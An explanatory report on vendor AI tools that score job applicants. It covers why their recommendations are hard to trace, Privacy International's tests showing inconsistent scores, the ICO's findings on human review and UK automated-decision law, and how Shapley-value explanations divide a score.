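# Vendor AI in hiring and personnel decisions: why recommendations are hard to trace and human review is hard to do

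## How a hiring score is produced and who can trace it

Vendor AI in hiring is software that an employer buys to score, rank or reject job applicants. The vendor is the outside company that builds or sells it. Most of these tools run inside or connect to an applicant tracking system, the software an employer uses to receive, store and sort applications. A tool may produce a match score (a number or grade for how well it rates an applicant's fit for a job), a place in a ranked list, a label such as "Strong", or a flag to advance or reject the applicant. All of these are recommendations, because each proposes how to treat a person.

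An applicant who wants to know why a hiring tool ranked her low needs a trace, which is a reconstruction of the inputs, model version, settings and human actions that led to her outcome. A trace requires a decision record, which is the stored data about her case.

Good figures on how many employers use these tools are scarce. SHRM, a US professional association for human resources, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations that use AI in human resources, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. Use in human resources was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100. SHRM did not weight the answers, and the report gives the sample size as 1,908 in the text but 1,722 in the methods note. Recruiting includes tasks such as scheduling interviews, so the share of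 employers that use AI to score applicants is probably below 27%.

MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* gives a much higher figure, 73%, from an online poll of 1,000 human resources employees that the CV-advice company ran in March 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI* that recent estimates of firms' general AI use differ by more than a factor of ten, and that paid online surveys of narrow groups can attract many impostors. That does not prove the 73% wrong, but it is a reason to prefer the SHRM figure. Estimates also depend on what counts as AI. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), a survey of British student recruiters, separates automation by preset rules from systems that learn from data. The share reporting full automation was 57% for numerical reasoning tests, while the share reporting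 AI-only systems was 15% for game-based assessments and 8% for other psychometric tests.

Employers use related tools on existing staff, for promotion, appraisal and dismissal. Workday's *Talent Marketplace Enablement*, for example, uses machine learning to analyse skills for talent management recommendations. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. It found that 23% reported tools for rewarding good performance and 14% reported tools for penalising poor performance. Among managers who use such software, 28% complained of unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, and 27% could not follow the tool's logic. The OECD found adoption of 79% in four European countries, while a study for the European Commission found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces automate decisions that managers used to make,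 as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. The OECD's broad definition, which includes software without any AI, helps explain the difference.

### From CV to recommendation

Marta, a fictional applicant, applies to a haulage company for a job as payroll administrator. The company uses an applicant tracking system whose vendor buys CV parsing from a specialist firm. The company has also added another vendor's scoring tool, which sends text to a language model run by a model supplier. Counting the employer, five firms handle her application. Real firms are linked in the same ways. Pinpoint, which sells an applicant tracking system, uses Affinda to parse CVs and OpenAI for language models. Crosschq's *Resume Screen* scores applications for employers whose tracking system comes from Greenhouse or Workday.

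Parsing software first converts Marta's PDF into fields for employers, job titles, dates and education. Any error here passes into every later step, even if those steps work correctly. For example, the parser might run together the two columns of her CV and attach the dates of a summer job to her six years in payroll. To discover this a year later, someone would need the original file, the parsed fields and the version of the parser that ran that day. The tracking system holds the file and the fields, but only the parsing firm knows what that version of its software did.

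A technical failure can also look like a poor match. Workday's *Concept*, a June 2023 administrator's guide to its Candidate Skills Match feature, lists cases in which the software cannot calculate a score, including an unsupported file format, too little skills data and an application in a language other than English. The screen then displays "Low" or "Unable to Score". A recruiter who sees "Low" cannot tell from the label whether Marta lacks the skills or the software failed to process her CV. Greenhouse avoids this confusion by labelling applications its tool cannot analyse "Needs manual review".

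Next the scoring tool extracts skills and normalises them, mapping different wordings onto one standard term. Marta wrote that she "did the wages for 300 drivers", and the tool stores "payroll processing". *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (2026), a report on a research competition in job matching, describes identifying and normalising titles, skills, education and languages as the usual basis of automatic matching. In the experimental pipeline of *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025), the language model may also infer missing details and implicit skills, so a profile can contain a skill that the applicant never claimed. A profile can also contain facts from outside the application. SquarePeg's *How scores are calculated* states that the company adds data to every CV about the firms listed on it.

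The job description goes through a similar conversion. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model rewrites each job description into fixed fields and leaves out dates, salary and soft skills. If the haulage company had asked for patience with drivers' queries, a pipeline of that design would drop the request before comparing the job with any candidate. Tracing this step therefore requires both the rewritten job description and the list of extracted skills, with each skill marked as stated by Marta, inferred by the model or supplied by an outside database. The scoring vendor holds all of this. Marta has seen none of it, and the employer may not have either.

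Then comes the comparison itself, for which vendors have three main techniques. Early tracking systems, according to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), searched for exact words and scored applicants by how often the words appeared. Anyone who has the CV and the word list can repeat that by hand. Later systems use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a phrase into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that phrases with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For a skill of Marta's with vector *a* and a required skill with vector *b*, the tool computes the cosine similarity:

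cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. So "wages" and "payroll" can match even though they are different words. But a human reader can't interpret the individual numbers in a vector, and a different model would produce different ones. To repeat the calculation, an investigator needs the exact embedding model, which the scoring vendor or its supplier holds.

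The third technique sends both texts to a large language model with written instructions, called the prompt. *AI Hiring with LLMs* has the model distribute ten points: up to four for work experience, two each for skills and education, and one each for self-evaluation and basic information. The system also retrieves the company's hiring criteria and gives them to the model. Tracing a score therefore requires the full prompt, the retrieved criteria, the model version, its settings and its reply. The model supplier runs the model, but the scoring vendor assembles the prompt and receives the reply, so the vendor is best placed to keep both. Tracing is harder when the model compares applicants with each other. *ConFit v3* (2026) prompts the model to rank several CVs from best to worst. Marta's rank would then depend on whose CVs were in the same batch, and nobody could show her the whole basis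 for it without showing her other people's applications.

The tool now turns the partial results into a total. SquarePeg, for one, uses a weighted average. Suppose Marta receives 80 for skills, 60 for experience and 50 for education, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 68

The haulage company has set its threshold at 70, so she falls below it. If the hiring manager had given skills a weight of 0.6 and education 0.1, the same CV would have scored 71 and passed. The employer chooses the threshold and the weights. SAP, for instance, lets hiring managers assign importance to categories such as skills or work experience, and the weights shape the score bands. These settings are stored in the scoring tool's configuration, and the next change overwrites them unless the software keeps a history. Greenhouse's Talent Matching tool keeps a record of which criteria and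 weights were active when a candidate received a match category.

Vendors make other choices themselves, and those choices differ. Workday's guide states that the calculation leaves out how recently a candidate acquired a skill, how long they used it and their total years of work. Zoho's *Mastering Zia Match Scores* says that a programmer who worked in Java this year scores higher than one who last used it five years ago. If Marta had last run a payroll five years ago, that gap would lower her score under Zoho's rule but not under Workday's. A "good match" can therefore mean different things in different products, and tracing a score requires the vendor's rules as they stood when it was produced.

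Finally, the system shows the recruiter an ordered list of applicants. Greenhouse groups candidates by match category and sorts each category by application date. The recruiter can click to see, for example, that a CV matched three of four required skills. Workday offers a breakdown of skills found and not found, if the employer has turned it on. Other vendors show less. Jobvite's *Talent Fit* describes a display that labels good matches but not weak ones, and PyjamaHR tells customers that it does not currently display detailed reasoning for a "High" match. The list changes with each new application, so a trace needs a copy of the list as the recruiter saw it, which only the tracking system could have saved. It also needs a record of what the recruiter opened before acting.

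Vendors and employers stress that a person makes the final decision. Greenhouse states that its tool never rejects or advances anyone automatically. *How we use artificial intelligence*, Vivian's notice to applicants, promises that recruiters review all the results of the tool Vivian buys from Ashby, another vendor. These statements identify who makes the decision but not what that person looked at first, and a recruiter who starts at the top of a long list may never reach Marta.

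### How the supply chain splits the evidence

Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) examine this division of work between firms in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. They searched three databases (Web of Science, Scopus and SSRN) for literature on AI hiring, bias and accountability, added policy and industry reports, and read three laws (the EU AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 and Colorado's AI Act). They used these sources to work out what each party controls and what it lacks. Vendors design the algorithms but see little of how employers deploy them. Employers choose the vendor and set the configuration but cannot inspect the algorithm, even though anti-discrimination law holds them liable for the result. Applicants can complain but do not know the scoring method or the filters. Outside auditors depend on access that vendors can refuse.

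The two researchers derive four problems, which they call "convolutions". In evaluation convolution, nobody can judge the parts separately, because a parser, a ranking algorithm and a threshold may each appear unbiased but discriminate in combination. In attribution convolution, the parties know that the outcome is discriminatory but cannot establish which component caused it. In remediation convolution, one party has the legal duty to fix the fault but another has the technical power to do so. Accountability convolution combines the other three, so that no single party can see and control enough of the system to answer for all of it.

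In one hypothetical case, an employer licenses a screening platform, and eighteen months into the contract the vendor acquires the specialist firm behind its matching model. The version in use differs from the one described in the fairness documentation. When a recruiter notices that the system filters out certain groups more often, the vendor points to the employer's thresholds and the employer points to the model's weightings. Neither can see the design choices made before the acquisition.

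The study is limited as evidence because Sharma and Molamohammadi did not examine a commercial system, read a contract or try to trace a real decision. They acknowledge that vendors protect such material as trade secrets, and they say their proposals are untested. Their boldest claim is that no single party could see enough to audit the integrated system even if everyone cooperated. That follows if each firm has kept only its own part and some parts no longer exist. It is less convincing where one firm has stored the intermediate results. Pinpoint, for example, says it logs the full prompt and response of every language-model request in its own database.

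### Four obstacles to a trace

People often call all of these systems "black boxes", a phrase that runs together four different obstacles. Each needs its own remedy.

One obstacle is secrecy. The weights and prompts behind Marta's score of 68 may be a page of plain text that any recruiter could follow, but the vendor treats them as a trade secret. A contract, a statute or a court order can require the vendor to disclose them.

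Even after full disclosure, a model's complexity makes its scores hard to explain. A large language model contains billions of numerical parameters, none of which is a rule about payroll clerks. The supplier's own engineers cannot look up why the model gave Marta 60 for experience rather than 70. Researchers have methods for estimating which parts of an input mattered, and a later section covers how far to trust them. Complexity makes a score harder to explain than to trace, because a firm can record a model's inputs and outputs without understanding the steps between them.

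Missing records are the hardest problem to repair, because no court can order a firm to produce what it never stored. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that vendors may not retain old model versions and that employers may not log their settings. Model suppliers keep data briefly or not at all. *Our Commitment to Innovation and Ethical AI*, an earlier Greenhouse policy statement, explained that OpenAI may keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days and then removes them unless the law requires otherwise. Ashby has arranged for OpenAI to retain nothing from its calls. Pinpoint keeps its detailed trace logs for 14 days, while its own database of requests follows the company's general retention policy. Firms have a sound reason to delete data, since CVs are personal data and each extra copy is a risk. But if Marta complains after three months, the model supplier will probably have nothing, and tracing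 the score will depend on what the vendor or the employer chose to keep. Keeping such records is feasible, as Greenhouse already lets employers export a packet for each candidate with the match category and the reasoning at the time of advancement or rejection.

The records may also exist but be spread across several organizations. In Marta's case, the tracking system holds the file, the parsing firm has the parser version, the scoring vendor has the prompt, and the employer's settings contain the threshold. Marta deals only with the employer, which has contracts with two of the other firms but perhaps not with the parsing firm or the model supplier. Even if all five were willing to help, they could match their records by application and time only if they had agreed on common identifiers beforehand.

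### Outputs that vary and models that change

When there is no record of how a language model scored a CV, putting the CV through the tool again is an unreliable way to reconstruct the result. The model writes its reply by repeatedly drawing the next fragment of text from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Vendors can reduce this randomness through a setting, but small numerical differences in how servers process requests can still alter a result. Pinpoint acknowledges the general problem in its account of its chatbot, which gives a prepared answer when a user asks what it can do, to avoid an "unpredictable response" from a language model. A tool scoring a CV has no prepared answer to give. If a second run gives Marta 72, that shows her score is unstable, but not how the tool arrived at 68. The next section reports UK investigators' measurements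 of how much scores vary between runs.

Some vendors try to limit the variation. In Greenhouse's *SkillMatchIQ* listing, the add-on's vendor claims to separate interpreting a CV from scoring it, and to use a deterministic engine for the scoring. A deterministic engine returns the same score whenever it receives the same inputs, but if a language model interprets the CV, those inputs can still change from one run to the next.

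Updates also make a score hard to trace. Pinpoint uses OpenAI's public commercial models and has no private copy, so OpenAI decides how long each version stays available. Once OpenAI withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the original run. Workday's software recalculates a match after edits to the application or the job posting, so the label on the screen today may not be the one the recruiter saw. Administrators who have switched the feature off can also reset the scores of all active applications, and Workday warns that they cannot undo this. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that employers who notice a shift in outcomes cannot tell whether the applicants or the algorithm changed. Recording the version used for each decision would at least narrow the possible causes.

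### Tracing, explaining, auditing and reviewing

Tracing Marta's case means establishing what happened: the parser misdated her payroll job, the model gave her 60 for experience, the weights produced a score of 68, below the threshold of 70, and no recruiter opened her CV.

An individual explanation gives the reasons one person received a particular output, as opposed to how the tool works in general. It is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output. "Limited payroll experience" would sound plausible to Marta and the recruiter, and it would even accurately describe the misread data, but it would leave out the parsing error that kept her from getting an interview.

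An audit examines the system across many cases. The most common kind in hiring law, the bias audit, compares a tool's outcomes across demographic groups. It could find no difference between men and women even if the parser garbled every two-column CV, and Marta would learn nothing from it about her own. But even a perfect trace of her application could not reveal that the tool disadvantages a group, because that requires comparing many cases.

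A review takes place before or after the outcome and can change it. Meaningful human review requires a reviewer with the evidence, competence, time and authority to make that change. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, works against such review. A reviewer overrides the tool when she disagrees with its output and records her own judgment in its place. A recruiter who opens Marta's CV, notices six years of payroll work and invites her to an interview has reviewed the recommendation well without tracing it. But if she only drags Marta's name into the interview column, the system records that Marta advanced but not that the recruiter disagreed with the tool, and the vendor never learns that its parser failed.

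## What UK investigators found in recruitment tools and employers' reviews

In January and February 2026 Privacy International, a London privacy campaign group, opened employer accounts on two recruitment platforms and applied for its own jobs. It wanted to know whether the same CV would always receive the same score, and how much a human reviewer could see and do. One platform, Manatal, is an applicant tracking system that also gathers public social media data about applicants. The other, Talenteria, screens CVs with language models from OpenAI and conducts video interviews. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* gives the results, and its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the procedure.

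### Identical CVs, different scores

The testers posted two of the organisation's old job adverts, for a Legal Officer and a Technologist, ten times each. Two staff members played the applicants. Each wrote a plain CV of their real education and work experience and submitted it once to each of the ten listings for their role. Because the CV and the job description stayed the same, any difference between the ten scores had to come from the software. The testers then sent the same CV ten times to a single listing, in case something about the separate listings had affected the result.

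Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the Legal Officer CV and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the Technologist CV. The scores also varied when all ten applications went to one listing. Manatal was steadier, scoring the Technologist CV at 28% in eight of its ten results.

The effect of a 1.73-point gap depends on the employer's cutoffs. In a second round, Privacy International used Talenteria's "Screening Rules", which sort applicants into folders by score: below 6 for rejection, 6 to 9 for an interview, and above 9 for an offer. Although all the Legal Officer applications contained the same CV, two scored below 6 and the rest did not. A real lawyer would apply once, so with that cutoff, chance could decide whether she got an interview.

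The sorting was also faulty. Every Technologist application scored below 6, but only two went into the reject folder. Both had scored 2.83, yet other applications with the same score did not go there. Three Legal Officer applications went into no folder. Two were the only ones that scored below 6, and the third scored 7 and should have gone to interview. Privacy International suspected a technical fault. The testers could not tell whether the boundaries at 6 and 9 were inclusive, but that would not explain what happened to the applications that scored 2.83 or 7. To trace such a case, an employer would need a log of how the rules ran as well as the score.

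On Manatal, the testers changed the job criteria instead. When they added a requirement for proficiency in Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian, French or Spanish, the Legal Officer's score rose from 60% to 70%, even though the CV listed no language qualifications. The software may have inferred proficiency in English because the CV was written in English, which would be reasonable, but the platform gave no explanation for the increase or its size.

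Talenteria also offered "knockout" questions, which disqualify applicants whose short written answers are unsatisfactory. One asked which coding languages the applicant knew, and the testers entered Java, C++, C#, Python and Javascript as the expected answer. The Technologist's answer named three of those five, along with Rust, SQL and the AI coding tool Claude Code. The software gave it one star out of four and the label "No match". The stated reasons were that Java and C# were missing and that the answer included languages outside the list. A recruiter might reasonably object to the missing Java, but few would penalise a programmer for knowing extra languages. Talenteria replied that knockout questions are for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work in a country, and that few customers use them. The setup page in the free trial did not include this guidance.

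### CVs from ChatGPT and scripted interviews

The testers also had ChatGPT write a CV for each role. They gave it the applicant's name, a list of previous jobs and the full text of the advert, and submitted the CVs unedited. The CVs left out the names of employers and universities. The Technologist's CV had the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" in place of a degree.

These CVs nevertheless scored higher on both platforms. On Talenteria, the Technologist's ChatGPT CV scored 4.57 every time except once, when it scored 4.4. The version the Technologist wrote never scored above 3.3 in the first round. On Manatal, the ChatGPT CV scored as high as 78%, against the usual 28%, although an identical submission scored only 55%. Privacy International also reports a gap of 3.67 points on Talenteria between the best ChatGPT CV and the worst human-written one. Random variation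 inflates that gap because it is measured between the extremes. The Technologist figures are better evidence because the two sets of scores do not overlap.

It is less clear what these results show. Privacy International describes the pattern as "AI favouritism" and suggests keyword matching as a cause. But ChatGPT was given the job advert, whereas the testers had deliberately kept their own CVs bare. A person who copied phrases from the advert might have gained just as much. Talenteria similarly said that a closely tailored CV can look better aligned because it contains more matching terms. A fairer test of AI authorship would have included a CV that a person had tailored to the job. The result still matters for human review because the score rose despite a missing degree, and a recruiter who opened the file would have seen the square brackets at once.

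In Talenteria's video interviews, a synthetic interviewer asks the employer's questions, adds its own follow-ups and scores the answers. The two staff members gave the same scripted answers across 16 sessions. The Legal Officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0 out of 10.

This test was less controlled than the one with CVs. The follow-up questions differed between sessions, and the testers gave the same polite non-answer to each one, which may have suited some questions worse than others. The interviewer also malfunctioned, sometimes repeating a question and sometimes waiting until the applicant prompted it. Some of the spread in scores may therefore reflect different conversations rather than inconsistent scoring, though applicants control neither.

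### What the reviewer could see and change

Recruiters on either platform saw a match score, a breakdown of the CV as the software had parsed it, and a short written assessment. After a Talenteria interview, they also had an average score, a score for each question, a summary, a transcript and the recording. Privacy International judged that the design of both products steered employers towards the scores and breakdowns and away from the CV. Neither platform showed how it had calculated a score from a CV or what weights it had used.

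The written assessments did not explain the scores. One Manatal summary for the Technologist, which accompanied a score of 23%, listed two required criteria as met, a graduate degree and knowledge of human rights, and noted a lack of experience in system administration and project management. A Talenteria summary for the Legal Officer, who scored 7 out of 10, put her relevant experience at under three years, below a seven-year threshold for a higher score, and described it as lacking depth in human rights. A recruiter can check the years of experience against the CV, but cannot work out from the summary why they lead to a 7 and not a 5. Identical applications also received differently worded summaries.

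At the time of the test, neither platform let a recruiter change a score. Talenteria also attached the interview score to the applicant without requiring anyone to approve it. A recruiter who watched the recording and thought the score too low could move the applicant to the accept folder, but the low score stayed.

Moving the applicant to the accept folder changes what happens to her next, but it doesn't correct her score, which can still harm her. Privacy International gives the example of a second recruiter who takes over the case and finds someone with a low interview score in the accept folder. The second recruiter may think this is a mistake, or may judge her more harshly because of anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence later judgments. (A later section covers experiments on this effect.) If the employer sorts its list by score, she will still appear near the bottom.

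Such a move does not necessarily mean the recruiter disagreed with the tool. They may have thought the score was right but wanted someone who could start sooner. Unless recruiters record their reasons in the software, the employer cannot count how often they think a score is wrong.

### Talenteria's reply and the limits of the test

Manatal did not respond to the findings. Talenteria (2026) replied that recruiters can now override the match score with their own. Privacy International welcomed this but pointed out that the software's score still comes first and remains the default. Talenteria did not say whether recruiters can also override the interview score, whether the system keeps the original match score, or whether it asks recruiters to give a reason for changing it.

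Talenteria had also switched its language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family and rewritten its scoring. The old scoring used broad default criteria, such as work experience, skills and education, which customers could adjust. The new scoring extracts more specific requirements from each job description. Talenteria therefore argued that the test might not reflect its current product, and added that it could not comment conclusively on each result without the test data and configuration details.

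That is a fair defence of the product, but it also shows how hard it is to trace a recommendation. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so a vacancy open for six weeks will usually span at least one release. Two applicants for the same job could therefore be scored by different versions. Some customers connect their own OpenAI account and choose among the supported models, so two employers may be using different models under the same product name. If the vendor needs the data and configuration to explain a past result, anyone else trying to explain it will need them too.

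Talenteria acknowledged that AI evaluation of CVs involves some variability, but added that qualified people may also weigh the same CV differently. Privacy International did not ask recruiters to score its CVs repeatedly, so its test cannot show that the software is less consistent than people. Privacy International answers that human recruiters can at least explain their reasoning, but this assumes that they know their real reasons and report them honestly. A better answer is that a tool that gives one CV both a 5.5 and a 7.23 only partly delivers a benefit of AI that Talenteria lists in its letter, which is applying the same criteria to every candidate.

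The test found a few clear cases of identical applications receiving different scores in products on sale. It covered only two products, in free trials, with two applicants and about ten runs per condition, so it cannot show how common such variation is across the market or how large it is in Talenteria today. The testers could not examine what applicants see or how they might challenge a result, and found nothing about challenging results on either company's website.

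### The ICO's audits of vendors

Privacy International saw only what a customer sees, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had earlier examined vendors' internal workings. Between August 2023 and May 2024, it audited consenting companies whose AI tools find, screen or select candidates. Auditors read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed privacy and technical staff. The audits excluded generative AI, so they did not cover language-model tools like Talenteria's. The ICO published the results in November 2024 as *AI tools in recruitment*. It made 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part.

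According to the ICO, the vendors had designed all these tools to support recruiters, not to decide for them. Most vendors had a person check the tool's outputs at some point. Vendors that made this check a formal stage trained reviewers in what to look for and how to record problems, but reviewers doing informal checks typically had no training and worked inconsistently.

Vendors also differed in what they learned from their customers. Some graded each part of a written application and let recruiters change the grades. They then checked the changed grades and a random sample of the others for scoring errors. Another vendor, whose tool searched for candidates, relied on recruiters to report unsuitable suggestions, but had not made this clear to them and gave them no way to do it. It also could not show that anyone else checked the results.

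One vendor had launched a grading tool without a planned accuracy test, on the basis that it was "at least better than random". The ICO noted in its favour that the grades were only indicative, that training materials for recruiting managers made this clear, and that recruiters corrected wrong grades and the tool learned from the corrections. It added that "better than random" would usually fall short of data protection law if a tool made decisions without human intervention. On this view, a weak tool may be acceptable if people check its output. Audits of vendors could not establish whether people do so, because the checking happens at the employer.

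The audits also show why an applicant may struggle to find anyone who will explain a score. One vendor's privacy policy referred applicants to the employers' policies, which referred them back to the vendor's. The vendor's contracts did not make clear who had to inform applicants. Several vendors wrongly classed themselves as processors, which are firms that handle personal data only on a client's instructions, and some had tried to make employers responsible for all compliance. Another vendor had not reviewed its risk assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to its tool.

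Vendors kept applicants' records longer than model suppliers kept the logs described in the previous section. They usually held candidate data for one or two years after a vacancy closed, and most let the employer set the period. But an applicant's file alone is not enough to trace a recommendation. The ICO recommended that vendors also record human reviews, including the reasons for any changes, and document when a person may override the algorithm.

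The ICO did not name the vendors or state how many it audited. Companies that agree to an audit may also be more careful than those that do not, so the findings cannot give a failure rate for the industry.

### Employers who believed that a person decided

The ICO then turned to employers. *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 that agreed to talk to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO says this was voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation. In the *Key findings* chapter, it adds that it does not identify any employer or tool, and that it examined how organisations work, not what happened to applicants.

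These employers used the tools mostly in the early stages of hiring, before anyone had spoken to the applicant. They used the tools for jobs that attract many applications and for graduate or early-career jobs, where applicants tend to have little on their CVs. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places on its apprentice and graduate schemes.

The ICO concluded that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions for at least some applicants, although most had told it that the software only supported decisions made by people. The ICO does not say how many of the 30 or so employers it meant.

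The disagreement is about what counts as a human decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the report, requires someone who can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. If that person merely applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate, the decision is solely automated. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* sets more concrete conditions. The reviewer needs the training to disagree with the tool, must be able to consider the data behind its recommendation, and should not give that recommendation disproportionate weight. A person must make every decision about whether an applicant moves to the next stage.

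Employers generally required hiring managers to look at scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand, and considered this enough. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants, so these applicants could get no human review even in a hiring round where managers reviewed the top scorers carefully.

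A case study in the ICO's chapter shows how this happens. A tool labels each applicant red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. Her training taught her to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them. She had the evidence and the training, and nothing in the example suggests that she lacked authority, but she did not consider those applications.

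Reviewing 10,000 applications at five minutes each would take one person more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Employers buy these tools largely to avoid that work. The ICO acknowledges that automation is designed to reduce human labour, but insists that a person must be meaningfully involved in the decision on every candidate, not only the high scorers. In its example of a compliant process, a recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and responses, can also consult the CVs, and then decides on each candidate. This is practical for fifty applicants, but for 10,000 it removes much of the time saved unless the employer first finds another lawful way to shorten the list.

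The ICO applies the same test to thresholds and rankings. In one of its use cases, a tool automatically rejects everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers invite the highest scorers to interview and manually reject the others without considering every application. The ICO classes both groups of rejections as solely automated, but not a decision that a manager makes after a face-to-face interview. Marta, the fictional applicant in the previous section, fell below the threshold, and no recruiter opened her CV. Under the ICO's test, her rejection was solely automated, and would be even if a manager cleared the remaining names with a single click.

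The ICO does not count an employer's choice of criteria and weights as human involvement in a decision, because that choice is made long before anyone applies and so cannot alter a particular outcome. Yet it exempts simple screening questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, even though a person also sets those rules in advance and software applies them. The ICO reasons that a yes-or-no rule involves no evaluation of the applicant, so the automatic rejection is not a "decision" in the legal sense. By that reasoning, Talenteria's knockout questions would not be exempt when the software had to interpret a written answer, as it did with the coding languages.

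The report's evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, because the ICO relied on what employers chose to provide and did not measure how long managers spent on each application. The report also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. That result is consistent with the ICO's findings, though surveys by companies in the recruitment market call for caution, as discussed in the previous section. But employers willing to show a regulator their hiring process probably thought it was in order, so there is little reason to expect better practice among those that did not take part.

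### UK law since February 2026

Whether a person really decides now determines which duties an employer has. The UK GDPR is the British version of the EU's data protection regulation. Under its old Article 22, an organisation could make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects in only three situations: the person had given explicit consent, a contract made the decision necessary, or the law required or authorised it. (European courts have ruled on the EU's own Article 22 and on the right of access in Article 15, and a later section covers those rulings.)

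The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed this, and the new rules have been in force since February 2026. The ICO explains that the old restrictions now apply only to decisions based partly or entirely on special category data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other data, employers may let software decide if they have a lawful basis for the processing and provide certain safeguards. The ICO describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

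The new Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. The safeguards in Article 22C require the employer to tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it and allow them to contest the outcome. Employers can avoid these particular duties by having a person genuinely consider each applicant, and the ICO leaves that choice to them.

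An employer that wrongly believes its managers are deciding gives rejected applicants no real review and no way to ask for one. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* shows that this was common. Most of the ICO's contact with employers took place under the old law, so it focused on duties that appear in both the old law and the new one. It did not see widespread evidence that applicants could make representations, obtain human intervention or contest a decision. Two employers offered a human review, but as a general way of handling disputes rather than as a legal right.

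Some of the safeguards did not work in practice. One employer used a chatbot to interview applicants, and the resulting score determined who would meet a person. Its follow-up emails told applicants they could ask for human intervention, but the employer had no procedure for handling such requests. Another employer's privacy policy listed the right to contest a decision but stated only that screening "may be automated", so applicants could not tell whether there was an automated decision to contest. A third had an online form for challenges but never directed applicants to the policy that contained the link to it.

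Almost all the employers said that rejected applicants rarely queried a decision, but the ICO says it cannot tell why from its evidence. Some applicants may be satisfied, but those who do not know that software rejected them have little reason to ask for a person to review the decision. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a tool works well.

The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), interprets the new articles in more detail. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the guidance requires employers to give people enough information to understand the decision and the specific aspects of their case that influenced it. Repeating the privacy notice is not enough. An employer using Talenteria as it stood in early 2026 would have struggled to comply. It could have told the Legal Officer that she had under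 three years of relevant experience, but nothing in her case could explain why two identical applications scored 5.5 and 7.23.

That requirement could still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, the ICO's website still labelled the guidance a draft in June, and no final version appears to have followed. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making*, the law firm Burges Salmon expected the code later in 2026.

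## Whether the reasons shown with a score are the real reasons

An employer that has to tell a rejected applicant what counted against her can use three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution divides a score among facts about the applicant. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have changed the result. The third kind, found in many newer tools, is a language model's own account of its reasons, written in prose. A simple scoring formula shows what attribution and counterfactuals can establish. Prose reasons are harder to assess because a language model has no such formula to compare them with.

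### One score, two sets of contributions

Suppose a vendor's tool scores applicants for a payroll job like this:

score = 50 + 4(years − 5) + 12(skills − 3) − 15(gap)

"Years" means relevant experience, "skills" is the number of required skills the applicant has, and "gap" is 1 for someone with a career gap and 0 for anyone else. The pass mark is 40. Joanna, an invented applicant, has four years, three skills and a career gap:

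50 + 4(4 − 5) + 12(3 − 3) − 15(1) = 31

She fails by nine points. To work out how much each fact contributed, vendors commonly use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Applied to a score, the method starts from a baseline applicant, swaps in Joanna's features one at a time and notes how much the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what has already changed, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average effect over every possible order. For feature *i* out of *n* features:

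φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. v(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have Joanna's values and the others have the baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The contributions always add up to the difference between Joanna's score and the baseline score.

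The order in which features are changed makes no difference in Joanna's case, because each feature adds or subtracts its own amount regardless of the others. Order would matter if the tool subtracted a further 6 points from anyone with both a gap and less than five years' experience, which would bring Joanna's score to 25. Starting from an applicant with five years' experience, three skills and no gap, changing the experience first lowers the score by 4 points, and adding the gap then lowers it by 21. In the opposite order, the gap lowers it by 15 and the experience by 10. The averages are −7 for experience and −18 for the gap, so each includes half of the extra 6-point penalty.

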